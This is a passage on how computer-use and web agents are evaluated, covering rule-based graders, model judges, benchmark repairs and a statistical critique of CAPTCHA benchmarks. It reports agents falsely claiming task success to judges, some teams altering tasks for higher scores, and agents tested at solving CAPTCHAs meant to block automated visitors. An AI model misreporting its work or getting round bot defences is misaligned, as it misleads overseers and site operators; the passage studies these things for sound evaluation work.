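In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by having six experts label 1,302 runs from five web benchmarks, regardless of the official verdict. The experts agreed with 83.8% of the successes that the official rules had recorded (the rules' precision), but the rules recognised only 55.9% of the runs that the experts considered successful. The experts therefore counted about one and a half times as many successes as the rules did.

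In one WebArena task, a user asks for the national park closest to Maine's largest city. The scoring rule requires exactly "Acadia National Park", so it rejects a full sentence that names the right park.

| Agent on WebArena | Success according to experts | According to the rules | According to a GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 30.8% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 25.6% | 50.0% |
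| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 29.5% | 52.6% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 18.4% | 27.6% |

The experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules and the model judge both ranked it below. All three scored the same runs, so luck in the runs can't explain the reversal. The table also supports the doubt about the first assumption. The experts judged at least 35% of the failures that the rules recorded for Claude to be successes, compared with at least 5% for Llama, the weakest agent.

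False successes can outweigh missed ones. If 16.2% of the 60% agent's successes were wrong, as the precision figure would suggest, its true score would be 60 − 9.7 + 4.3 = 54.6%. Correcting only the failures would then raise its score to 64.3%, further from the true one. This is only an illustration, because it combines error rates from different sets of runs.

Human labels are imperfect too. When a second annotator labelled one agent's WebArena runs, the two annotators agreed on 89.3% of them. An expert working on *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) rechecked 30 of the cleaner-looking successes in AgentRewardBench and judged 8 to be failures. In one of those failures, the agent was asked to find an item whose picture was a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot.

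Evaluators can also test a grading program before any agent runs. *Veritas* (2026) describes a model that reads the program, writes answers designed to expose its faults, and submits them to the real program. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, the grading programs for 27 of 82 tasks accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one. The share of wrong verdicts in actual runs could be different, since an agent might never submit those answers. The results give the benchmark's designers a list of faults to fix.

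### Model judges

A model judge can recognise a correct answer in unexpected wording, but it can also be misled by an agent's false account of its own work. Lù and colleagues tested 12 model judges, and none reached a precision of 70%. In one task, a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the cereal in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it. These judges used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models do better.

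In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) introduced WebJudge, a judge that doesn't read the agent's final answer because agents often make false claims there. WebJudge lists the task's requirements, picks out the relevant screenshots and then decides whether the agent succeeded. The team tested it on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and at least two people labelled every run. With OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge matched the human labels on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge using the same model.

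WebJudge's success rates differed from those of human evaluators by an average of only 3.8 points, but the difference varied by agent. WebJudge scored OpenAI's Operator at 58.3% instead of 61.3% and Claude Computer Use 3.7 at 47.3% instead of 56.3%, which widened Operator's lead from 5 points to 11.

A small gap in success rates can also hide many individual errors. *StructAgent* (2026) checked a similar judge on 150 runs and found 14 missed successes and 7 false successes. The judge was wrong on 14% of the runs, but the errors partly cancelled out, so the success rate was off by only 4.7 points.

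Long runs are especially hard to judge. *OSReward* (2026) tested eight judges on OSWorld runs and found that 88% of their errors were false successes. On runs of more than 16 steps, accuracy fell from 76% to 57%, and the share of failures that the judges accepted rose from 20% to 37%. The judges were given only the last five screenshots, which often aren't enough to confirm what happened earlier. In an experiment on step limits, a higher limit produces longer runs, so some of the apparent gain might come from the judge accepting more failures. Xue and colleagues found that WebJudge, which can use screenshots from the whole run, still agreed fairly well with people at 80 steps.

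Giving the judge more than screenshots can help. *WebRetriever* (2026) describes NavEval, which also uses the requests that a page sends to its server to check whether a search filter took effect. Its verdicts matched people's on 97.0% of runs by three Online-Mind2Web agents, compared with about 85 to 87% for versions of WebJudge. NavEval also used a newer model, so the request logs may explain only part of the improvement. An agent limited to screenshots should not see these logs, but the grader can still use them.

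No single judge is best on every benchmark. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 runs of phone agents. On AndroidWorld, the judge that had done best on the other benchmarks was right 90.6% of the time, while the best judge was right 95.1% of the time. Judges missed successes when a change, such as a deletion, left no trace on the screen, or when they relied too heavily on the final screenshot. An evaluator should therefore compare a judge's verdicts with human verdicts on a sample of the benchmark's runs that includes both successes and failures from every agent being compared.

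### The repairs to OSWorld

OSWorld shows how much work a reliable verifier takes. Its developers spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before its release in 2024. XLANG Lab later collected reports of about 300 more faults from AI companies and other users, and around ten people spent two months fixing them for the July 2025 edition.

Many of the faults came from websites that had changed. Speedtest.net had removed the export button that one task needed, and bookings had become impossible because their dates had passed. The lab changed checks that depended on a page's HTML to use its URL instead, lengthened booking periods from four months to at least eight, and flagged tasks likely to change again. Other sites had begun to block automated visitors. For these, the lab added proxies, which route traffic through another network address, or moved the task to a similar site, such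 as from SeatGeek to Ticketek.

Loading delays could ruin a task before the agent started. One setup script pressed the down key eight times to place the cursor on the ninth line of a document. If the word processor was still loading, the cursor ended up somewhere else. The lab made such scripts wait until the program was ready.

The verifiers also rejected valid solutions. One task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, and the grader didn't allow for both ways of treating the empty line between them. The developers had marked another task, changing a code editor's background, as impossible, but an agent could do it by installing an extension. The lab mostly changed the grading programs rather than the instructions, to keep new scores as close as possible to the old ones. Even so, scores from before and after the repairs aren't directly comparable.

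The repairs didn't remove every fault. The 57 OSWorld failures in the audit above came from the repaired edition, and 10 of those verdicts were still wrong. Faults last so long partly because a team that finds one gains little by reporting it. According to XLANG Lab, teams ended up with their own versions of the benchmark, and some changed tasks to get higher scores.

### Scoring the course of a run

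Even a correct verdict doesn't show how an agent succeeded or where it failed. *OSWorld-Pro* breaks 305 desktop tasks into 2,814 subgoals, most of which depend on earlier ones. Its main score is the share of tasks on which an agent completed every feasible subgoal, as judged by GPT-5.6 Sol. The judge agreed with people on whether a subgoal was complete 94.1% of the time, nearly as often as a second person did (95.6%).

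| Model | Tasks with every feasible subgoal done | Steps per task | Steps per completed subgoal | Steps per failed subgoal | Steps per impossible subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 108.7 | 9.9 | 28.7 | 39.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 76.0 | 7.2 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53.3 | 4.9 | 8.2 | 17.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 42.2 | 5.1 | 12.5 | 20.2 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 201.3 | 21.2 | 64.3 | 80.7 |

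Claude Opus 5 scores 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro and 83.4% on OSWorld, but the gap doesn't measure the effect of checking subgoals because the tasks also differ. OSWorld-Pro tasks use an average of 3.45 applications, compared with 1.34 in OSWorld, and some run on less common versions of Linux.

The subgoals are more useful for explaining step counts. Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 score about the same, but Sonnet 5 takes 33 more steps per task. The biggest differences are on subgoals that it never completes, including impossible ones, where it takes four times as long to give up. Kimi K3's step count is the lowest in the table, but this does not show efficiency, since it completed only 58% of the feasible subgoals, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its subgoal, and a log of steps and minutes would show only that the run was long.

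WebStep, a browser benchmark, records progress without a judge. Chung, Byun and colleagues built each of its ten websites around a formal model of the site's possible states (*Where Did It Go Wrong?*, 2026). Every click passes through that model, so the harness can record what the click achieved. For example, selecting the search box, typing a query and pressing Enter become a single transition called "search".

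The benchmark has 1,800 tasks, such as adding a particular bag to a shopping cart. Several items often look identical in the list of results and differ only on their own pages, so the agent has to open them. Three small agents had similar success rates but different weaknesses.

| Agent | Overall success | Found the right item | Finished after finding it | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 37.1% | 49.2% | 73.9% | 35.0 |
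| Fara-7B | 35.7% | 47.3% | 75.0% | 18.9 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 34.4% | 43.3% | 78.6% | 28.3 |

UI-TARS was better at finding the right item, and GUI-Owl was better at finishing the task once it had found the item. On 1,800 tasks, the first difference is well beyond chance, but the second is only just beyond it. Fara took about half as many steps as UI-TARS, but it had seen less of the relevant information than any other agent by the time it acted. A developer could use these results to decide what to train each agent on.

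Chung and colleagues also compare successful and failed runs of the same task at the last state they share. This shows whether the failed run took a wrong turn, acted too early or kept going when it should have finished. The method needs a site that reports its own state, so it wouldn't work on most live websites.

A much simpler check would be to have a program search any log with screenshots for repeated actions that leave the screen unchanged, allowing for pages that are still loading. In 29.5% of the genuine failures in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, the agent kept repeating an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page still showed "No Results".

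### Runs that crash, get blocked or stop early

Some runs end without a clear success or failure, and evaluators treat them differently.

| What happened | How evaluators treated it |
|---|---|
| The site blocks automated visitors | *CAP* and Xue and colleagues remove such sites before testing |
| The environment repeatedly times out | Lù and colleagues left out two runs |
| The agent reaches the step limit | Chung and colleagues count a failure |
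| The agent stops just before the final action | Chung and colleagues count a success |

Chung and colleagues call the last rule a "safe pass". It applies when an agent has reached the right item and knows enough to act, but doesn't place the order or send the message. They introduced it because some agents, such as Fara, consistently failed to take the final step, and they wanted to measure searching and reasoning. The rule is also fair to an agent that its makers have trained to ask before spending money. But someone who expected a delivery would call the run a failure, as the experts did when the agent left the cereal in the cart. All the published WebStep success rates use the safe pass, so readers can't tell how much it raised each agent's score unless the rates without it are published too.

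An agent can finish a task and still reach the step limit. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* counts 707 AgentRewardBench runs that exceeded their step budget, 94% of which people had labelled as failures. In the other 40 or so, the agent had apparently done the task but hadn't stopped. A verifier that checks the final state would pass many of these runs, while one that requires the agent to declare the task done would fail them all.

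In an invented example of how much these rules matter, an agent attempts 100 tasks. It solves 60, gets 20 wrong and stops just before the final action on 5. Of the other 15 runs, 5 time out, 4 crash and 6 reach a site that blocks them.

| Rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every run | 60/100 | 60.0% |
| Leave out crashed and blocked runs | 60/90 | 66.7% |
| Also leave out runs that timed out | 60/85 | 70.6% |
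| Also count early stops as successes | 65/85 | 76.5% |

The same runs produce scores that differ by more than 16 points under different scoring rules. The rules can also change a ranking. A second agent that solves 63 of the 100 tasks, with no crashes or blocks, leads by 3 points if every run counts but trails by almost 4 if the evaluator excludes the first agent's crashed and blocked runs.

Leaving runs out can bias the results because the excluded runs are rarely a random sample. Longer runs have more time to crash, and a site may block an agent for clicking too quickly. Runs that time out should count as failures because the time limit is part of the test, but runs that crash for reasons the agent didn't cause should be repeated. If a site blocks one agent, it is fairest to leave that task out for every agent, though this can hide a weakness in an agent that gets blocked more often. The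 evaluator should therefore publish how many runs timed out, crashed or were blocked, so that readers can apply a different rule.

### Live websites or fixed copies

Tests on live websites use pages that people visit, but those pages change. Xue and colleagues checked 650 tasks from Mind2Web, a 2023 dataset, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had outdated reference solutions. Agents can also take shortcuts on live sites. An agent that only searched Google and opened a result solved 51 of 100 sampled WebVoyager tasks.

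*CAP* reduces these problems while still using live websites. Its 420 tasks, spread across 108 sites, use relative dates, accept ranges instead of exact values, and often allow several correct answers. The designers also tried to prepare and test each task within about a week. Scores will still drift as the sites change, so *CAP* recommends publishing the date of evaluation with every score. Readers can then see when two scores may not be comparable, but the date doesn't correct for the difference. For example, *CAP*'s results table includes both commercial agents tested in late 2025 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model that probably saw later versions of some pages.

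Even a live benchmark covers only part of the web. *CAP* started with 139 popular sites and removed 31 that blocked automated visitors or required a login. It also excludes purchases and sending email, because a mistake would have real consequences. Its scores are weak evidence of how an agent would handle those sites or actions.

Fixed copies of websites make purchases and messages safe to test and give every agent the same pages. In WebStep, each task has exactly one right answer, and an evaluator can recreate the same conditions a year later. But its ten sites use invented data and leave out personal recommendations, changing content and pages that load in stages, so an agent that does well there may still struggle on a real shop. Copies can also become outdated if a task depends on today's date. *WebPageBench* (2026), which runs on a local copy, repairs such tasks automatically. It measures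 success from events that the page records and logs the agent's claim separately, so an evaluator can count how often an agent wrongly reports success.

Fixed copies of sites are better for comparing two agents, because on live sites a gap of a few points could come from a changed page. Live sites are more useful for deciding whether an agent is ready for real use. Evaluators who do compare agents on live sites should run every agent on each task on the same day and from the same kind of network address, and save the screenshots so that others can check the verdicts after the pages change.

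## A case study: the protocol of one CAPTCHA benchmark

Several live-web benchmarks leave out sites that block automated visitors. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) instead presents a benchmark made entirely of CAPTCHAs designed to be easy for people and hard for browser agents. The paper came out in February 2026 and later appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML. Its written protocol limits effort and access, scores one attempt per puzzle and keeps a log, so it is a good test of how much a reader can learn about a score from such a protocol.

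The puzzles belong to 27 families. In 16 families the agent selects pictures or cells, and in the others it enters a number or text, clicks a position or drags pieces. Software generates the puzzles and their answers for 25 families, and people made the puzzles for the other two. The full set has 519 puzzles, with 20 per family except for two families, which have 11 and 8. A subset that costs less to run has five puzzles per family, or 135 in total.

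The benchmark limits the number of steps and the duration of each attempt. The agent gets "no privileged access beyond what a normal user/automation script can observe", so it cannot read hidden labels from the DOM. The harness resets the agent before each puzzle, and the main score is pass@1. The log records screenshots, actions with their positions and times, the number of steps, the duration and, where available, the number of reasoning tokens.

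### Scores for people and models

In a small study, people solved 98.8% of the puzzles. Liu and colleagues tested six models in the Browser-Use harness, all at high reasoning settings.

| Model | Puzzles attempted | Puzzles solved | Published pass@1 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | 5.9% | 3.0 to 11.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | 3.2% | 1.6 to 4.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | 3.0% | 1.2 to 7.4% |
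| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | 0.5 to 2.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 519 | 6 | 1.3% | 0.5 to 2.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | 0.9% | 0.4 to 2.2% |

The numbers of solved puzzles are calculated from the published rates for each family, and the intervals are Wilson intervals for those numbers. Each published score is the average of the 27 family rates, so a success raises the score more in a small family. It adds 0.46 percentage points in the family of eight puzzles and 0.19 in a family of 20. Gemini 3 Flash therefore scores 3.2% although it solved only 2.7% of the puzzles.

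GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ran only on the subset because they were slow and expensive. GPT-5.2's headline score of 5.9% therefore represents eight solved puzzles, too few to rank the models. Claude solved four, all in different families from GPT-5.2's eight. If both models attempted the same 135 puzzles, there were 12 that only one of them solved. Two equally capable models would split those 12 at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 39% of the time. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3 Flash could also be due to chance.

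People clearly outperformed the models. The top of GPT-5.2's interval is still more than 87 points below the human result. People solved at least 90% of the puzzles in every family, while no model solved more than 60% in any family.

### Limits without numbers

The paper doesn't give the step limit or the time limit. The example commands in the benchmark's code repository, MetaAgentX's *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, set a limit of 50 steps and no time limit. Liu and colleagues may have used different limits for the published scores, since they ran the browser in a visible window and the examples don't. The repository also refers readers to a separate guide for the paper's settings.

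The missing time limit matters because some models took 16 to 77 minutes per puzzle, while people took an average of 31 seconds. GPT-5.2 sometimes spent up to an hour on a single step, so any time limit must have been longer than an hour or have excluded the time spent waiting for the model. With a ten-minute limit, GPT-5.2 might have solved almost nothing. Its 5.9% success rate was measured under unknown step and time limits, so nobody can reproduce it from the paper alone.

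Liu and colleagues argue that this slowness is a second layer of defence, since an attacker can't wait an hour for each puzzle. But they report severe queues at the model providers, so the durations partly reflect how busy the servers were.

The puzzles may also have had their own timers. The paper lists short expiry times among its measures against reusing answers, but doesn't say how short they are. If these timers were running during the tests, a slow model could have given the right answer too late. They can't have stopped every slow attempt, because GPT-5.2 solved eight puzzles. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* describes this kind of failure on existing CAPTCHAs, where GPT-5 in Browser-Use reasoned for so long and changed its selections so often that it timed out significantly more often.

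The paper reports that running GPT-5.2 on the evaluation set cost about $3,122. According to MetaAgentX, the costs for the two models run on the subset are extrapolated to all 519 puzzles, so GPT-5.2's 135 attempts actually cost about $812, or roughly $100 per solved puzzle. Gemini 3 Flash cost $6.50 for the full set, or 46 cents per solved puzzle. Liu and colleagues conclude that automated attacks would be ruinously expensive whatever the budget, but their figures support this only for the expensive models.

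### What the agents could read

At each step, the agent received a screenshot, basic page information such as the address, and a filtered list of interactive elements from the DOM. According to one part of the paper, this list also contained puzzle-specific fields, such as a page variable for the current puzzle. Another description of the agent's input in the paper omits these fields.

The access rule allows whatever "a normal user/automation script" can observe, and a script can read page variables, so the input arguably complies with it. The input may still violate the ban on hidden labels, depending on what the variable contained. It probably didn't contain the answers, since a model that could read them would have solved far more than 6% of the puzzles. It may have contained the puzzle's type or settings, which could help an agent a little. One complete example of the agent's input would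 show what the variable contained.

The harness may also have lowered the agents' scores. Zhang and colleagues, who built the CaptchaArena puzzles, write that Browser-Use can't handle some CAPTCHAs that require fine-grained interaction. They cite another benchmark, MirrorCAPTCHA, where every Browser-Use agent scored zero on 6 of 18 puzzle types. Some of the zeros in Next-Gen CAPTCHAs could have the same cause. Browser-Use can drag, though, since Claude Opus 4.5 solved three of the five puzzles in one drag-and-drop family.

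### Two scores for the same agent

Claude Opus 4.5 in Browser-Use scores 3.0% in the paper's main results and 1.48% in its comparison of harnesses. Both scores are for the 135-puzzle subset, so they correspond to four and two solved puzzles.

Chance could explain the difference, since a second run of the same agent could easily solve two puzzles more or fewer. The reasoning setting may also have differed, since the main results specify extended thinking at a high level and the comparison names only the model. The puzzles may have differed too. According to MetaAgentX, the software generates some puzzle families on request and repeats a puzzle only if the evaluator supplies the same seed, a number that fixes the random choices. The published figures give no reason to prefer any of these explanations. Publishing the seed, settings and outcome of every attempt would let readers trace the cause.

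The discrepancy for Claude also affects the comparison of harnesses. On the subset, Claude solved no puzzles in CrewAI, two in Browser-Use and six in Claude Cowork. Liu and colleagues call this a clear separation, but the gap between six and two could easily be chance, and it shrinks to six to four if the main result for Browser-Use is correct. The gap between Claude Cowork and CrewAI is more convincing, because a gap that large would occur about 3% of the time if the two harnesses were equally good. However, it is the largest of three possible comparisons, which weakens the evidence.

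### Puzzles that one model had already failed

Liu and colleagues made a pilot set for each candidate family of puzzles, with 20 puzzles where software could generate them. They included a family in the benchmark only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of its pilot puzzles and people solved more than 90% of a sample of ten.

Selecting tasks because a model failed them biases that model's score downwards, since some of the failures are bad luck. If Gemini 3 Flash could really solve 40% of the puzzles in a family, it would still have a 13% chance of solving five or fewer of the 20 pilot puzzles, and the family would be admitted. New puzzles from such a family would reveal the higher rate. Gemini 3 Flash's best family rate in the final test was 18.2%, so few such families can have been admitted. However, if the final test reuses some pilot puzzles, their results would still bias the score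 downwards.

Liu and colleagues did not use the other five models to select the puzzles, so those models' scores are better evidence of difficulty. Four of them scored even lower than Gemini 3 Flash, so the puzzles are hard for models from several companies, not just for the one used as a filter.

The selection removed families that people found difficult, so their score of 98.8% is probably higher than it would have been on all the candidate families.

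This is a sensible way to build a defence, since a website needs puzzles that people can solve and agents can't. But it makes the scores a poor guide to how well agents solve CAPTCHAs in general. In the same paper, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved every puzzle of one older type and 80 to 90% of another.

### Steps, time and reasoning against success

Liu and colleagues used their logs to check whether agents did better on the families where they worked longer. They ranked the families by pass@1 and by other measures, such as the average number of steps, and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation. This is 1 if two rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed and about 0 if they are unrelated. They did this for Gemini 3 Flash on the new puzzles and on a set of older ones.

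On the older puzzles, success had a weak positive correlation with steps and duration, but a negative one with reasoning tokens. On the new puzzles, all the correlations were close to zero. Liu and colleagues conclude that more steps or more reasoning would rarely help an agent with the new puzzles.

The correlations are weak evidence for that conclusion because Gemini 3 Flash solved so few puzzles. It solved none in 19 of the 27 families, so those 19 tie for last place. The other eight differ by only a few solved puzzles, and a single lucky success would move a family above all those still tied. A family with a true success rate of 5% would still score zero on 20 puzzles 36% of the time. Real differences between the families, and any link between those differences and the number of steps, would therefore be hard to detect.

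Even with the ties in these success rates, the correlation could have reached about 0.8 if the eight families with any success had also had the most steps, ranked in the same order by steps as by success. The result is evidence against a link that strong, but it doesn't rule out a modest one, such as the weak correlation on the older puzzles.

A correlation across families also doesn't show what would happen if the same agent worked longer on the same puzzle. Some families need more clicks than others, and if those families also have clearer pictures, steps and success will rise together even if extra steps don't help. The negative correlation with reasoning tokens is just as hard to interpret. A model may reason longer because it is already confused, which is how Liu and colleagues explain it, or long reasoning may cause timeouts like the ones Roundtable found.

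Liu and colleagues also ran a more direct test by changing how much Gemini 3 Flash reasoned.

| Reasoning setting | Pass@1 | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| minimal | 0.6% | none |
| low | 1.9% | 5,300 |
| medium | 2.5% | 12,900 |
| high | 3.2% | 18,500 |

The model solved about three puzzles with minimal reasoning and 14 with high reasoning, a difference that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. More reasoning therefore helped this model, although its success across families had almost no correlation with reasoning tokens. As Liu and colleagues note, the gain is small in absolute terms, since the model still failed about 97% of the puzzles.

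Running the agent under several step limits would test the value of extra steps in the same way. A higher limit would probably not help in attempts where the agent stopped too soon. In one example from the paper, the agent submitted a wrong answer on its sixth step, while the repository's examples set a limit of 50.

### The rules of other CAPTCHA benchmarks

Other CAPTCHA studies from 2026 state their limits and access rules more or less completely. *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,000 puzzles of seven types and introduces the ReCAP agent. CaptchaArena's test set has 4,000 puzzles of 20 types. *Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents MVCAP-Bench, which has 600 puzzles based on moving images.

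| Benchmark | Limit per attempt | What the agent receives | Best general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-Gen CAPTCHAs | steps and time, without numbers | screenshots and filtered page data | GPT-5.2, 5.9% |
| ReCAP's test set | 5 steps, or 8 for two puzzle types | screenshots | Gemini 3 Flash, 59.9% |
| CaptchaArena | 15 steps | screenshots | Gemini 3.5 Flash, 69.2% |
| MVCAP-Bench | no numbers in the main text | screenshots | GPT-5.4, 20.8% |

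The scores in the last column can't be compared with one another because the benchmarks use different puzzles and different rules. GPT-5.4 is newer than any model in the Next-Gen CAPTCHAs results. It scored 56.8% on ReCAP's test set, 49.4% on CaptchaArena and 20.8% on MVCAP-Bench, but these scores don't show how it would do on the Next-Gen puzzles.

The five-step limit can allow more than five actions, because Chen and colleagues count each call to the model as a step, and one call can return several actions. Successful attempts took an average of 2.2 steps for GPT-5.4 and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. These averages leave out failed attempts, so they don't show how often the limit stopped an agent. The comparison with Halligan, an older specialised system, is loose because Halligan had no step limit and attempted only 100 puzzles per type.

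The published rates also suggest that the models didn't all attempt the same puzzles, although the paper describes a single fixed set. GPT-5.4 solved 58.94% of the text puzzles, which fits 89 out of 151. OpenAI's older computer-use agent solved 36.02%, which fits 58 out of 161. Neither percentage is possible with the other total. The rates for the remaining puzzle types also fit two different mixes of types, each totaling 1,000 puzzles. This difference probably has little effect on the overall scores, but it rules out an exact puzzle-by-puzzle comparison between models tested on different sets.

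In CaptchaArena, every system works from screenshots and acts by screen position, without an accessibility tree or numbered boxes marking page elements. An attempt ends when the page submits an answer or the agent reaches 15 steps, and it succeeds only if the server accepts the submitted answer. CaptchaArena's own agent attempted each puzzle five times, and its pass@1 is the average over those attempts. The other systems attempted each puzzle once.

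Zhang and colleagues also publish how often agents submitted an answer. The small model they started from, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 11.4% of the puzzles. It averaged 56.6% on the four puzzle types that submit automatically but scored at most 0.5% on each of the 16 types where the agent has to submit, so its low overall score came mostly from not finishing. After training, it submitted an answer in 96.8% of attempts and solved 70.5% of the puzzles. On Dice Count puzzles, however, it still submitted in only 54.4% of attempts, which partly explains its 5.7% score there. A submission rate would be just as useful for Next-Gen CAPTCHAs, where agents sometimes submitted too early.

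Both papers test a puzzle type called Bingo, and their scores are hard to compare without knowing the protocols. Liu and colleagues report that leading models, including GPT-5.2, solved 80 to 90% of the older Bingo puzzles. On CaptchaArena's version, the newer GPT-5.4 solved 20.0%, while Gemini 3.5 Flash solved 93.5%. OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become that much worse at Bingo. The two tests used different puzzles and step limits, and only Liu and colleagues gave the model a list of page elements. Any of these differences could explain the gap, as could the models' reasoning settings.

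MVCAP-Bench assumes an attacker who may read the DOM and the accessibility tree, but it tested agents that worked from screenshots alone. Its scores therefore measure how well agents see the moving images, not how well the puzzles would withstand an attacker with page data.

Each MVCAP puzzle has six possible answers, so random guessing would score about 16.7%. People scored 99.6%. The paper's summary gives the best agent's score as 16.8%, from GPT-5.4 in Browser-Use, but the same model reached 20.8% with its own computer-use tools. On 600 puzzles, 20.8% is clearly above guessing for a single agent, but less clearly so for the best of 13 combinations of model and harness. At the first of the three levels, seven of the ten models in Browser-Use scored exactly 13.5%. Independent guesses would hardly ever agree so closely, so the models may have chosen the same option, such as the first, whenever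 they couldn't see the target.

MVCAP-Bench also has a control version that keeps the questions, answer options and web page but removes the moving background that hides the target. GPT-5.4's score in Browser-Use rises from 16.8% to 61.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 13.8% to 68.0%. The agents can therefore operate the page and pick an answer, and the hidden target causes most of their failures. This comparison is much stronger evidence about the cause than a correlation between steps and success. An easy version of each Next-Gen family, with the same controls and answer format, would make it possible to count how many failures come from the puzzle and how many from the harness.
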